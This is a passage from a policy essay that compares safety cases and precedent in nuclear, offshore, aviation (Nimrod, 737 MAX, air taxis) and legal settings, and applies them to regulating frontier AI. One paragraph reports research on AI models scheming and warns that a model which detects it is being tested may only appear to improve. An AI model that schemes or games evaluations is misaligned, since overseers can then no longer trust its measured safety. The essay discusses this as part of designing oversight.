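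The taskforce's account should be read with some caution, because ministers had asked it to find ways to build nuclear plants faster and more cheaply, and its report doesn't cite the evidence behind its case studies. The report also acknowledges that the British nuclear industry has an excellent safety record. Even so, the dose targets are a clear example of drift towards strictness, which does harm if it delays plants that would replace more dangerous sources of energy.

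The UK government accepted this diagnosis in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), which said that the industry's interpretation of tolerable risk "has drifted over time" towards excessive caution. The government planned to have an expert panel clarify which risks are acceptable, to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and to have regulators publish revised guidance by December 2026. The guidance would make operators responsible for identifying relevant good practice, including practice from other dangerous industries.

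Fingleton wanted to go further and replace gross disproportion with a general test of proportionality. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, noted gratefully that his test was "substantively identical" to the one it had proposed. The firm was entitled to make its proposal and did so openly, but rewriting a standard gives interested parties an opening to influence it that a long line of separate decisions doesn't. The government also intends to give ONR a statutory objective to further economic growth, along with climate and security goals. The growth objective would be a partial return to the arrangement Britain ended after Piper Alpha, when it took offshore safety away from a department that promoted oil production.

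### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also fail completely. The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that had been in service with the Royal Air Force since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. The plane exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

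The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. The danger had developed in three stages. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, its successor company extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment followed in about 1989. Ground crews dealt with fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but no one treated them as a warning. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

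The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002, and the Nimrod's should have caught the problem. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Three organisations shared the work, and each let the fire hazard through:

| Organisation | Its job | What Haddon-Cave found |
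|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | It left 40 per cent of hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the one that destroyed XV230, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| The ministry's Nimrod team | Manage the project and deal with the remaining hazards | It gave the project to a fairly junior person, didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable" |
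| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Give independent advice | It approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports |

Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed this saw the safety case as paperwork.

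Thirty years without a fire of this kind is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If such fires happened at random across the fleet at an average rate of one every ten years, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 30 years. The aircraft and its use also changed over that period. It had flown for about 20 years before it had permanent refuelling equipment, and the air force had used it much more heavily since the late 1990s. A good record is evidence about the version and conditions that produced it, so somebody has to check how much of it still applies when these change.

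Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, described the failings of military safety cases more generally in a speech to nuclear engineers. In Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he complained that consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, and described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring decades of wear. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed, though the crews and mechanics there knew the aircraft best. The ministry's officials accepted the supposedly finished case during a PowerPoint presentation.

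Similar problems had appeared on the railways. At Lord Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. If auditors check only whether a company follows its safety case, that case can't become a sound precedent, because nobody has decided whether it was adequate, which is what a later company would want to know.

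The Ministry of Defence owned the Nimrod and both commissioned and accepted its safety case, whereas an oil company has to convince HSE. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness authority and short "risk cases" written within the services with help from crews and mechanics. METR has read AI companies' reports far more closely than QinetiQ read BAE's, but the companies still accept their own reports, as the ministry did.

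### Confirmation bias and the accident record

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the trouble lies partly in the task itself, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports this and explain away the rest. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave similarly complained in his speech that safety cases tend to become "self-fulfilling", but he still considers them invaluable if used properly. He endorses a suggestion from safety engineers at the University of York that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is needed.

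The suggestion helps, but a writer can also be biased towards concluding that the risks are controlled. An opponent or a regulator who is willing to say no is probably a better remedy than different wording. Even then, the regulator has to ask whether the argument is right, which the ministry's Nimrod team failed to do.

The objection is harder to judge without good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents, and Leveson found little when she reviewed the subject in 2011. HSE formally evaluated the 1992 offshore regulations, but a new regulator, new goal-based rules and Cullen's other recommendations arrived at about the same time. Every operator also had to comply, which left no similar British platforms without safety cases for comparison.

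Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that safety cases work. Companies had been producing gas or oil in British waters for 21 years when Piper Alpha exploded. If disasters of that size happened at random once every 21 years on average, there would be about a one-in-five chance of having none in the 33 years since the regulations took effect. The record could therefore look the same even if safety cases had made no difference. Data on smaller events, such as gas leaks, could provide stronger evidence because there are many more of them.

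### What AI safety cases have left out

Frontier AI researchers borrowed the safety case partly because other dangerous industries used it. Feakins and colleagues argue that the researchers left out much of what made it useful. In their view, AI safety cases mostly try to show that a finished model is safe to release because testers haven't found it doing anything dangerous. Aircraft makers test their engines too, for example against bird strikes, but the argument for an engine's safety also covers the choices its designers made from the start. An equivalent argument for an AI model would explain what the developer removed from the training data and why it chose one training method over another.

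Feakins and colleagues also want developers to begin by listing hazards, then try to eliminate each one, reduce those they can't eliminate, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Listing hazards doesn't guarantee safety, since the Nimrod's safety case included such a list. But Haddon-Cave was able to use the list to establish that BAE had left the fatal hazard open and that the ministry's team had later called it tolerable. If an AI developer reports only test results, an investigator may be unable to find out who judged a known danger acceptable.

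The criticism applies less well to some recent work. Anthropic's pilot report examined specific pathways to catastrophe, and OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 deal with safety cases for training. Feakins and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that frontier AI lacks established standards. An offshore operator can start from good practice and argue about the exceptions, whereas an AI developer has to argue for nearly everything.

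They suggest that the British test of reasonable practicability could also help with existential risks, where the possible harm seems infinite and even a tiny probability seems unacceptable. The test isn't enough by itself, because if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to reducing its probability, and a developer would have to take every precaution that helped at all. A regulator would first have to decide what level of risk is tolerable, as Britain has done for radiation.

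The test would be more useful for particular safeguards. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. In that work, training a model to reason about rules against scheming cut the measured rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A regulator could recognise that training as good practice for a defined class of models. The next developer would then have to use it, show that another method worked at least as well, or prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Recognition would also have to cover how developers measure the rate, since a model that detects it is being tested may only appear to have improved.

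## Aircraft approval, from special conditions to general rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sometimes has to judge a kind of aircraft that nobody has certified before, so it can't start from established good practice as a British oil operator can. It then writes standards for that one aircraft, and after a few such decisions it may write general ones. It did this for electric air taxis, largely in public. But in 2017, before that work began, it approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a variation on a 1967 design, without properly examining new software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

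### Standards for a single aircraft

To get a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a new design, a manufacturer has to show that the design meets the agency's codified rules. Sometimes the design has a feature that the rule writers didn't foresee. The regulation *Special conditions* requires the FAA to write extra standards when a "novel or unusual design feature" makes the existing ones inadequate. These special conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. They bind only the maker of that aircraft, but anyone can read them.

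The FAA normally publishes draft special conditions with its reasons, takes comments, answers them and then issues a final version. In *Special Conditions* (2006), for example, it proposed standards for the rolling manoeuvres that the Airbus A380 had to withstand. When the public has already had a chance to comment on earlier special conditions on the same subject, the FAA often issues new ones as final and takes comments afterwards. It did so for a Textron business jet in 2017 and the Airbus A330 in 2018, both times to protect electronic systems against unauthorised access from inside the plane. An earlier decision therefore saves the next applicant time, even though it doesn't formally bind anyone else.

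Writing nearly the same conditions again and again eventually becomes a burden. In *Certification of Turbojets* (2009), the FAA proposed new general rules for small jets, partly to "eliminate the current workload" of special conditions and exemptions. It adopted the rules in 2011.

### From two air taxis to general guidance

An electric air taxi takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. The FAA, which calls such aircraft "powered-lift", had no airworthiness standards for them. It first planned to certify the winged ones as small aeroplanes with special conditions. According to the aviation news service The Air Current, it decided in April 2022 to treat them as a special class instead and write a complete set of criteria for each model. The FAA publishes these criteria in draft and takes comments, as it does for special conditions, though the two are legally distinct.

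The FAA's proposals for Joby's aircraft and Archer's aircraft came out six weeks apart.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2018 | Joby applies for a type certificate |
| 8 November 2022 | The FAA proposes criteria for Joby |
| 20 December 2022 | The FAA proposes criteria for Archer |
| 8 March 2024 | The FAA publishes final criteria for Joby |
| 24 May 2024 | The FAA publishes final criteria for Archer |
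| 12 June 2024 | The FAA publishes draft guidance for the whole class |
| 18 July 2025 | The FAA issues the final guidance |

Only two final decisions preceded the general draft, the second by 19 days. The Air Current described the two sets of criteria as "nearly identical", so most of the changes came earlier, when the FAA revised its proposal for Joby.

In the final *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Joby, the FAA responded to 46 commenters, including Archer and several other competitors, a pilots' union, and regulators from Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. Some wanted a higher safety target. The FAA kept its proposed minimum, "essential performance", and added an optional approval called "increased performance". To earn it, an aircraft must be able to reach its destination or an alternate landing site after any failure that isn't extremely improbable.

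The FAA also replaced the older rules' concept of "loss of thrust", which had meant complete engine failure. Joby's aircraft has six tilting propellers under computer control, and one of them could produce too much thrust or get stuck pointing the wrong way. The final criteria therefore refer to a "critical change of thrust", which covers the direction of the thrust as well as its strength. The FAA dropped a proposed requirement for a device to deter birds. It also declined to adopt the European standards in full, explaining that its own criteria covered only the design because it approves operations separately.

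The general guidance, *Type Certification*, includes both levels of performance. A request made in comments on one company's aircraft therefore became part of the standard for the whole class of battery-powered craft of up to 12,500 pounds with no more than six passenger seats. The aviation magazine *Flying* lists other changes, including updated propeller standards and the use of flight profiles instead of minimum speeds. A company whose design fits the criteria no longer needs its own round of public comment. If a design has an unusual feature that the criteria don't cover, the FAA still proposes standards for that aircraft.

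An applicant can also ask to use the criteria from an earlier approval, its own or a rival's. The FAA should then check them against the latest technology, experience in service and changes to the rules. This guards against drift better than the FDA's process for medical devices, where an old predicate can remain usable without such a check.

The guidance is voluntary, so it is not yet a codified rule. The FAA did issue a binding rule on powered-lift in October 2024, which DLA Piper's *New FAA rule charts a path for deployment of air taxis* (2024) summarises, but it mainly covers pilots and operations. The published criteria also leave out much of the detail, because they set goals and the company and the FAA then agree on how to demonstrate that the aircraft meets them. For Joby, they do this in "issue papers", which the FAA doesn't normally publish, so a competitor can read the goals Joby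 has to meet but not exactly how it proved that it met them.

It is also too early to tell whether the criteria are strict enough. The FAA acknowledges that these aircraft have no service record and expects at least 300 hours of reliability testing. So far, the air taxi case is good evidence that a regulator can openly turn individual decisions into a general standard, but not that the standard will prevent accidents.

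### Lithium batteries on the Boeing 787

The FAA issued special conditions for the 787's lithium-ion batteries in 2007, after public comment. In January 2013, regulators grounded the plane worldwide after two battery incidents. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, accident investigators blamed inadequate FAA oversight and flawed assumptions in Boeing's safety assessment. Both the FAA and the Boeing employees acting on its behalf had missed critical deficiencies. The public could comment on the standard, but not on the assumptions Boeing used to show compliance. The same weakness did much more damage on the 737 MAX.

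### What the 737 MAX inherited

Boeing launched the MAX, the twelfth derivative of the original 737, in 2011 to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

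On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people the following March.

The FAA had approved the MAX under the Changed Product Rule, which lets a manufacturer amend an existing type certificate instead of applying for a new one. Changed parts, and the areas they affect, normally have to meet the latest rules. But the manufacturer can use older rules if it shows that:

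1. the change isn't significant;
2. the change doesn't affect the part in question; or
3. meeting the latest rule would add little to safety or would be impractical.

The FAA asked experts from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to review the approval. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), this Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the rule, which worked for separate changes, didn't adequately cover their cumulative effects or interactions.

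The sensor is the clearest example. Boeing hadn't changed it since the previous 737, and MCAS didn't affect how it worked, so the rule didn't require a new assessment. But MCAS relied on the sensor, so a bad reading could now make the plane dive, a danger that didn't exist on the older 737 because it had no MCAS. The review team recommended that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change", a small addition that would have covered the sensor.

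The team found no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety features. FAA guidance on which changes required a new certificate covered large structural changes but not software. Boeing also obtained an exception from rules on crew alerts, arguing that a modern alerting system would be impractical and expensive. Such systems, which help pilots decide which warning to deal with first, had been common on newly certified planes since 1982. The House committee's staff thought one might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

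Boeing inherited assumptions as well as equipment. FAA guidance for test flights allowed about one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing treated those four seconds as a design assumption for ordinary pilots. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the surface on the tail that tilts the plane up or down, by 0.27 degrees a second:

*0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees*

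Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome a movement of that size. The review team found no studies supporting the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". A court can ask whether the reason for an old rule still holds, but it seems that nobody was required to ask that in this case.

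### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA initially delegated about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans and handed over more as the project went on, including the safety documents related to MCAS, which it had first kept. The review team believed that direct FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

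The House committee's staff put more emphasis on conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan, and the staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA.

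Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed turns, but in March 2016 two senior managers approved a more powerful version that could move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House staff couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

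The staff called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture". They wrote for the Democratic majority, and their report is much harsher in tone than the technical review. But much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and survey, and the review team independently found signs of undue pressure.

### Separating drift from capture

A well-staffed FAA with no ties to Boeing would have avoided some of these failures but not others.

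| Failure | Cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had to reassess the unchanged sensor | Drift | Both sides followed the rule |
| The MAX lacked modern crew alerts | Mostly drift | The rule allowed an exception for impracticality, so the design fell further behind newer planes |
| Boeing presented MCAS as part of an old system | Concealment, with some capture | Boeing kept the FAA poorly informed, but a person acting for the FAA agreed to the plan |
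| Boeing's representatives felt pressure | Capture | Their employer had an interest in the decisions they made for the FAA |
| FAA managers overruled their own experts about lightning protection on the 787 | Capture, if the House staff are right | The managers sided with Boeing on a safety question |
| An office of 45 people oversaw a unit of 1,500 | Neither by itself | Even an independent regulator would miss things with so few people |

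Drift also gave Boeing a reason to conceal what was new. The FAA examined new features more closely than old ones, so Boeing could save time and money by making a new feature look old. The review team thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper on this new use of the stabiliser. It recommended special conditions for such cases if the existing rules were inadequate. The FAA already had this procedure, and later used a version of it for air taxis, but the people who could have started it for MCAS didn't know enough about the feature.

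### The case for delegation and the 2020 reforms

Most aviation authorities delegate some approval work, because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand their designs best. The review team wrote that with adequate FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". Delegation was common in the decade or so before its report, when only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline, so it can't be as dangerous as it looks from the MAX alone. That record is weaker evidence about the approval of new designs, since most flights were on planes that had been in service for years. Still, if the FAA did all the work itself, it would need far more engineers and would probably have to hire many of them from Boeing.

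Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Makers of airliners must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can control critical functions without a crew command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them can face fines. The agency can't delegate key safety findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react. The law also requires the FAA to work with foreign regulators on assessing changes in the context of the whole aircraft.

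These changes address the main failures but haven't fully fixed them. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. The 2020 law also set a two-year deadline after which the FAA couldn't certify an airliner without modern crew alerts. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features. That was a reasonable compromise for pilots who switch between versions of the same plane, but it also exempted the old design that had prompted Congress to write the rule.

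### Deciding what counts as new in AI

The FAA's work on air taxis had four advantages over its approval of MCAS. The agency gave notice of the standards it proposed, took comments from people with reasons to find fault, answered them publicly, and wrote the standards itself. Competitors were especially useful critics because they understood the technology and expected to face similar standards. They might have wanted weaker standards, but pilots and foreign regulators were there to push for stricter ones.

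None of this would help with an AI model if its developer could decide that nothing about the model was new. Under the EU Code, a developer makes its own initial judgment that a model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. The AI Office could require developers to report every new function and every major change in how a model uses an old one, and then decide which of these need a new safety case. Assessors inside the companies could help find changes that developers had not reported, but they would have to be employed by someone else, unlike Boeing's representatives, who were employed by Boeing.

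A regulator should also ask about unchanged parts that affect the new ones. Suppose Larch 2, the invented model from earlier, has a filter that warns users about files that may contain malware. Larch 3 has the same filter and a new feature that deletes any file the filter flags. If the developer examines only what it changed, it will test whether Larch 3 deletes the file the filter flagged, but not how often the filter flags safe files. A false alarm, which used to waste a few seconds of a user's time, could now destroy a hospital's records.

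The FAA's timetable would be much too slow for AI. The FAA took two years and eight months to go from the first proposed criteria for an air taxi to general guidance, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in under six months. For familiar subjects, an AI regulator could do as the FAA does and issue conditions that take effect at once, then revise them after comments. For a feature that nobody had assessed before, taking comments first would be safer, even if it delayed the release by a few weeks.

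## How judge-made rules change in courts and at the US labor board

The FAA planned its move from particular decisions to general standards. Many lawyers and economists believe that case law improves without a plan, because litigants keep challenging bad rules and judges keep refining the rest. The evidence is mixed at best for an AI regulator hoping to begin with rough decisions about safety cases and get better ones in time. A study of one commercial rule found that American courts hadn't settled it after 35 years, and the US labor board, which regulates relations between unions and employers, often reverses its own precedents after a change of president.

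### Why litigants might weed out bad rules

Economists call a rule efficient if it produces the greatest total benefit after subtracting everyone's costs. Richard Posner argued in 1973 that appeals court judges have personal incentives to choose efficient rules. In 1977, Paul Rubin and George Priest separately explained how the law could become efficient even if judges didn't care about efficiency.

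Rubin assumed both sides would face the same rule again and would go to court when changing it was worth the expense. An inefficient rule costs the side it burdens more than it benefits the other side. The burdened side will therefore spend more attacking the rule than the other side spends defending it, and will keep returning to court until a judge changes it. Once the rule is efficient, attacking it again isn't worth the money, so the parties settle.

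Priest assumed that inefficient rules lead to larger losses and that people are more likely to go to trial when more money is at stake. On these assumptions, courts reconsider inefficient rules more often than efficient ones, so the efficient ones last longer, even if judges decide at random and the parties don't care about future cases.

Suppose litigants challenge a bad rule in 30 per cent of years and a good one in 10 per cent, and the judge then tosses a coin to choose between them. The chance of a change each year is 15 per cent for the bad rule and 5 per cent for the good one. In the long run:

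*share of time under the good rule = 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05) = 75 per cent*

The good rule would still prevail half the time if judges chose it in only one challenge out of four. But the law never settles in this example. If judges decide by tossing a coin, a good rule lasts 20 years on average before a judge replaces it with the bad rule.

Both arguments hold only if the people hurt by a bad rule go to court. In frontier AI, a rule that is too strict costs developers money immediately, so they have a reason to challenge it. A rule that is too lenient may hurt nobody until there is an accident, and the victims of a catastrophe may be unable to sue. Litigation could therefore remove strict rules faster than lenient ones, even where the strict rules were better.

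### Biased judges and finer distinctions

Judges also have political views and disagree about what is good for society. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, model this by assuming that some judges favour one side. In their model, judges must respect an earlier case unless they distinguish it, which takes effort.

Take a rule about when owners are liable for dog bites. The first court to decide the question sets a threshold for how aggressive a dog must be, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the notation of Ponzetto (2010), in *Political Economics*, a set of lecture slides on the model, each kind of judge prefers a different threshold:

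*unbiased judge: λ ÷ (1 + λ)*

*judge who favours owners: λπ ÷ (1 + λπ)*

*judge who favours victims: λ ÷ (λ + π)*

Here λ is the harm from wrongly holding an owner liable, relative to the harm from wrongly letting one off, and π measures how polarised the judges are. If λ is 1 and π is 2, the three thresholds are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.33.

Suppose the first judge favours victims and sets the threshold at 0.33. A later judge who favours owners can't simply raise it to 0.67. She has to find a relevant difference between the cases, such as the victim having provoked the dog, and she'll take the trouble only if she dislikes the old rule enough. Her motive may be partisan, but provocation does matter to who should have been more careful. The rule now depends on two relevant facts, so it can sort cases more accurately. As judges with opposite sympathies add their own distinctions, their biases also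 tend to cancel out.

Distinguishing makes the law better on average, though a biased judge can still draw the new distinction in the wrong place. In an earlier version of the work, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005) found that the law becomes fully efficient "only under very special circumstances". Overruling is less beneficial than distinguishing because a judge who only replaces one threshold with another adds no new fact to the rule.

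### Case law in a changing field

Giacomo Ponzetto and Patricio Fernandez compared case law with statutes in 2008. They assumed that judges have different preferences but that precedent partly binds them, so each decision moves the rule only some of the way towards what the judge wants. A simplified version is:

*new rule = (1 − a) × old rule + a × judge's preferred rule*

If *a* is 0.2, each judge moves the rule a fifth of the way toward the rule that judge prefers, so over time the law averages the judges' preferences. Provided those preferences vary independently around the best rule, the law's typical distance from that rule falls to √(*a* ÷ (2 − *a*)), or one third, of an individual judge's. A statute isn't averaged this way, because it reflects the preferences of whoever controlled the legislature when it passed. Ponzetto and Fernandez concluded that case law does better in the long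 run if the best rule stays the same, even when legislators represent the public better than individual judges do.

AI fits that condition poorly. If the best rule moves one unit between decisions, the law in this example ends up five units behind it. A regulator could catch up by giving precedent less weight, but then each decision would depend more on who made it. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that most of the judges share.

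*Democracy, Judicial Attitudes and Heterogeneity* (Guerriero, 2009) is less favourable to case law. In its model, the biases of appeal judges offset one another but make precedent volatile, whereas a legislature chooses stable rules that are biased only if legislators take bribes. Case law can therefore do better only where political institutions are weak or people's preferences differ widely. Someone who fears that AI companies will capture the legislature has a reason to prefer case law, but would have to accept less predictable rules.

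### The economic loss rule in 461 decisions

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested whether judges converge on a rule. Posner had proposed the efficiency theory and Shleifer had helped build the model of distinguishing, so both had some reason to hope that judges do.

They chose the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from suing for negligence when they have lost only money. If a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in the rain, the owner can't sue in negligence for the cost of refitting them, though she may have a claim under her contract. She can sue in negligence if the rain ruins her furniture. The rule is probably efficient in construction, because owners and builders can agree in advance who will bear such losses.

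The researchers read every state appeal decision they could find that applied the rule to a construction dispute between 1970 and 2005. For each of the 461 decisions, they recorded the state, date, level of court and types of party, whether the parties had a contract, and the main exception the court applied, if any. They called an exception "generally recognized" if the vast majority of states accepted it, as with fraud or damage to other property, and "idiosyncratic" if other courts had rejected it. Each decision with an idiosyncratic exception had a counterpart with similar facts in which a court applied the rule.

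| What the court did | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule | 290 | 63% |
| Made a generally recognised exception | 114 | 25% |
| Made an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

For about two decades, courts made fewer and fewer exceptions of either kind, and the law seemed to be converging. From the mid-1990s, idiosyncratic exceptions became more common again. The researchers admit that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have reported convergence. They found nothing in the construction industry that explained the reversal.

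States also differed widely. Courts made exceptions in 53 per cent of California's cases but only 16 per cent of New York's. Colorado held that builders owed homeowners a duty that neighbouring Utah rejected. The researchers couldn't explain the differences with economic growth, the way states choose their judges, or the judges' politics. The US Supreme Court endorsed the rule in 1986, but its decision didn't bind state courts on state law and had little lasting influence.

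The law failed to converge mainly because courts distinguished earlier cases in ways that other courts refused to follow. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, the law improves through distinguishing, but the model assumes that each new judge builds on the last one's distinction. State courts don't have to build on one another's. Some states may have settled the question internally, and experience seems to help, since courts in states with more of these cases made fewer idiosyncratic exceptions. An AI regulator that made only a few decisions a year would gain that experience slowly, and regulators in Brussels and Sacramento could diverge as Colorado and Utah did.

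The study covers only one rule, on the disputed border between contract and negligence, where disagreement is likely to be more common than usual. Its search also missed early decisions that didn't mention the rule by name. And a defender of the common law could argue that the contradictory decisions rested on factual differences that the coding left out. But judges who made idiosyncratic exceptions often faced disagreement from their own colleagues, who dissented in 19 per cent of those cases and only 9 per cent of cases with generally recognised exceptions.

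### Parties who choose their cases

Companies can settle the lawsuits they would probably lose and fight the rest, which is another reason to doubt that litigation improves the law. Marc Galanter made this point in his 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, which distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurers, who go often. An accident victim wants as much money as possible from her only case, while a repeat player can afford to lose money on one case if that gives it a better rule for the next hundred.

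Suppose 20 people have claims of $5 million each against the developer of Larch 2, the invented model from earlier, all depending on the same unsettled legal question. The first plaintiff has strong facts and a 60 per cent chance of winning. If her case settles the question for everyone, the developer's expected loss is 60 per cent of $100 million, or $60 million. But her own claim has an expected value of only $3 million at trial, so she accepts $4 million to settle. The developer also settles with the next ten plaintiffs. The twelfth was careless and has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, so the developer takes his case to trial.

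*11 × $4 million + 0.10 × 9 × $5 million = $48.5 million*

The developer saves $11.5 million on average, before legal fees, and will probably get a favourable precedent. The judge may have decided the twelfth case correctly, and nobody bribed or misled them. But later lawyers who read the decision will see no mention of the eleven stronger claims.

Rubin's theory has the same weakness, because if only one side cares about future cases, the law moves in that side's favour whether or not the result is efficient. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, which will all appear in court repeatedly and mostly want lenient rules, while most people injured by their models will sue only once. Judges may favour injured plaintiffs out of sympathy, though they can help only those whose cases reach them. In the construction cases, courts made idiosyncratic exceptions 18 per cent of the time when a weak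 plaintiff faced a strong defendant, compared with 7 per cent when both were strong.

Developers will also face some repeat players, such as state attorneys general, insurers and groups like Public Citizen, that care about future cases. A cloud provider whose servers an AI agent has damaged can afford to turn down a settlement. A developer with expensive safeguards may even want a strict precedent that forces its rivals to pay for the same ones.

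A regulator that approved safety cases would have a similar problem if a developer could withdraw a weak case just before a refusal. The published decisions would then be mostly approvals, and the next developer would learn little about what fails. The regulator could prevent this by publishing its provisional reasons even when the developer withdraws.

### The choice that *Chenery* gives agencies

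American agencies can often choose between writing a general rule and developing a standard by deciding cases. The leading case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), which concerned the managers of a water utility's holding company. The managers had bought the company's preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. They committed no fraud, but the purchases would have given them more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The SEC insisted that they give up the preferred shares at cost plus dividends.

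In 1943, the Supreme Court rejected this order because the SEC had based it on earlier court decisions that didn't support it. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time based on its own experience of how managers could exploit a reorganisation. The managers objected that the SEC had never issued a rule against such purchases, and that any rule it made now could apply only to future ones.

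The US Supreme Court upheld the second order. It said that agencies, unlike courts, can make rules in advance and should do so as far as possible. But it saw "a very definite place for the case-by-case evolution of statutory standards" in three situations: the agency couldn't have foreseen the problem, doesn't yet know enough to set a firm rule, or faces problems too specialised and varied for one. The choice between making rules in advance and developing them case by case is mainly the agency's. If it announces a new standard in a case, it can apply that standard to the parties unless the unfairness of doing so outweighs the harm of not applying it.

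All three situations are common in frontier AI. The two decisions also give an agency a reason to explain its orders properly, because a court will uphold an order only on the grounds the agency itself gave.

Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawyers have read far too much into the 1947 decision. They point out that only four justices joined the opinion, and they think agencies that make law by deciding cases raise serious constitutional problems. Their view was unusual for decades, but some judges have recently moved towards it.

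### Who employs the workers at a recycling plant

The National Labor Relations Board oversees union elections and decides complaints against employers and unions. It has made most of its policy by deciding individual cases and has rarely written general rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Skepticism Over NLRB Labor Policy Power Set to Spread* (2026). The president nominates the board's five members for staggered five-year terms.

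Browning-Ferris ran a recycling plant in Milpitas, California, where a staffing agency called Leadpoint employed many of the workers. When those workers sought a union, the Board had to decide whether Browning-Ferris was their "joint employer" and therefore also had to bargain with the union. Under a narrow test, a company is a joint employer only if it directly controls matters such as pay or hiring. Under a broad test, indirect control can be enough, and so can a contractual right to control that the company has never used.

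| Date | What happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The Board announces a new test and finds that Browning-Ferris is a joint employer | Broad |
| December 2017 | The Board overrules that decision in another case | Narrow |
| February 2018 | The Board withdraws the 2017 decision because a member should not have taken part | Broad |
| February 2020 | The Board issues a written rule | Narrow |
| July 2020 | The Board finds that Browning-Ferris is not a joint employer, as applying the 2015 test to it would be unjust | Narrow |
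| October 2023 | The Board issues a new written rule | Broad |
| March 2024 | A federal court in Texas strikes down the 2023 rule before it takes effect | Narrow |
| 23 February 2026 | The Board finds that Browning-Ferris is a joint employer after all | Broad, for older cases only |
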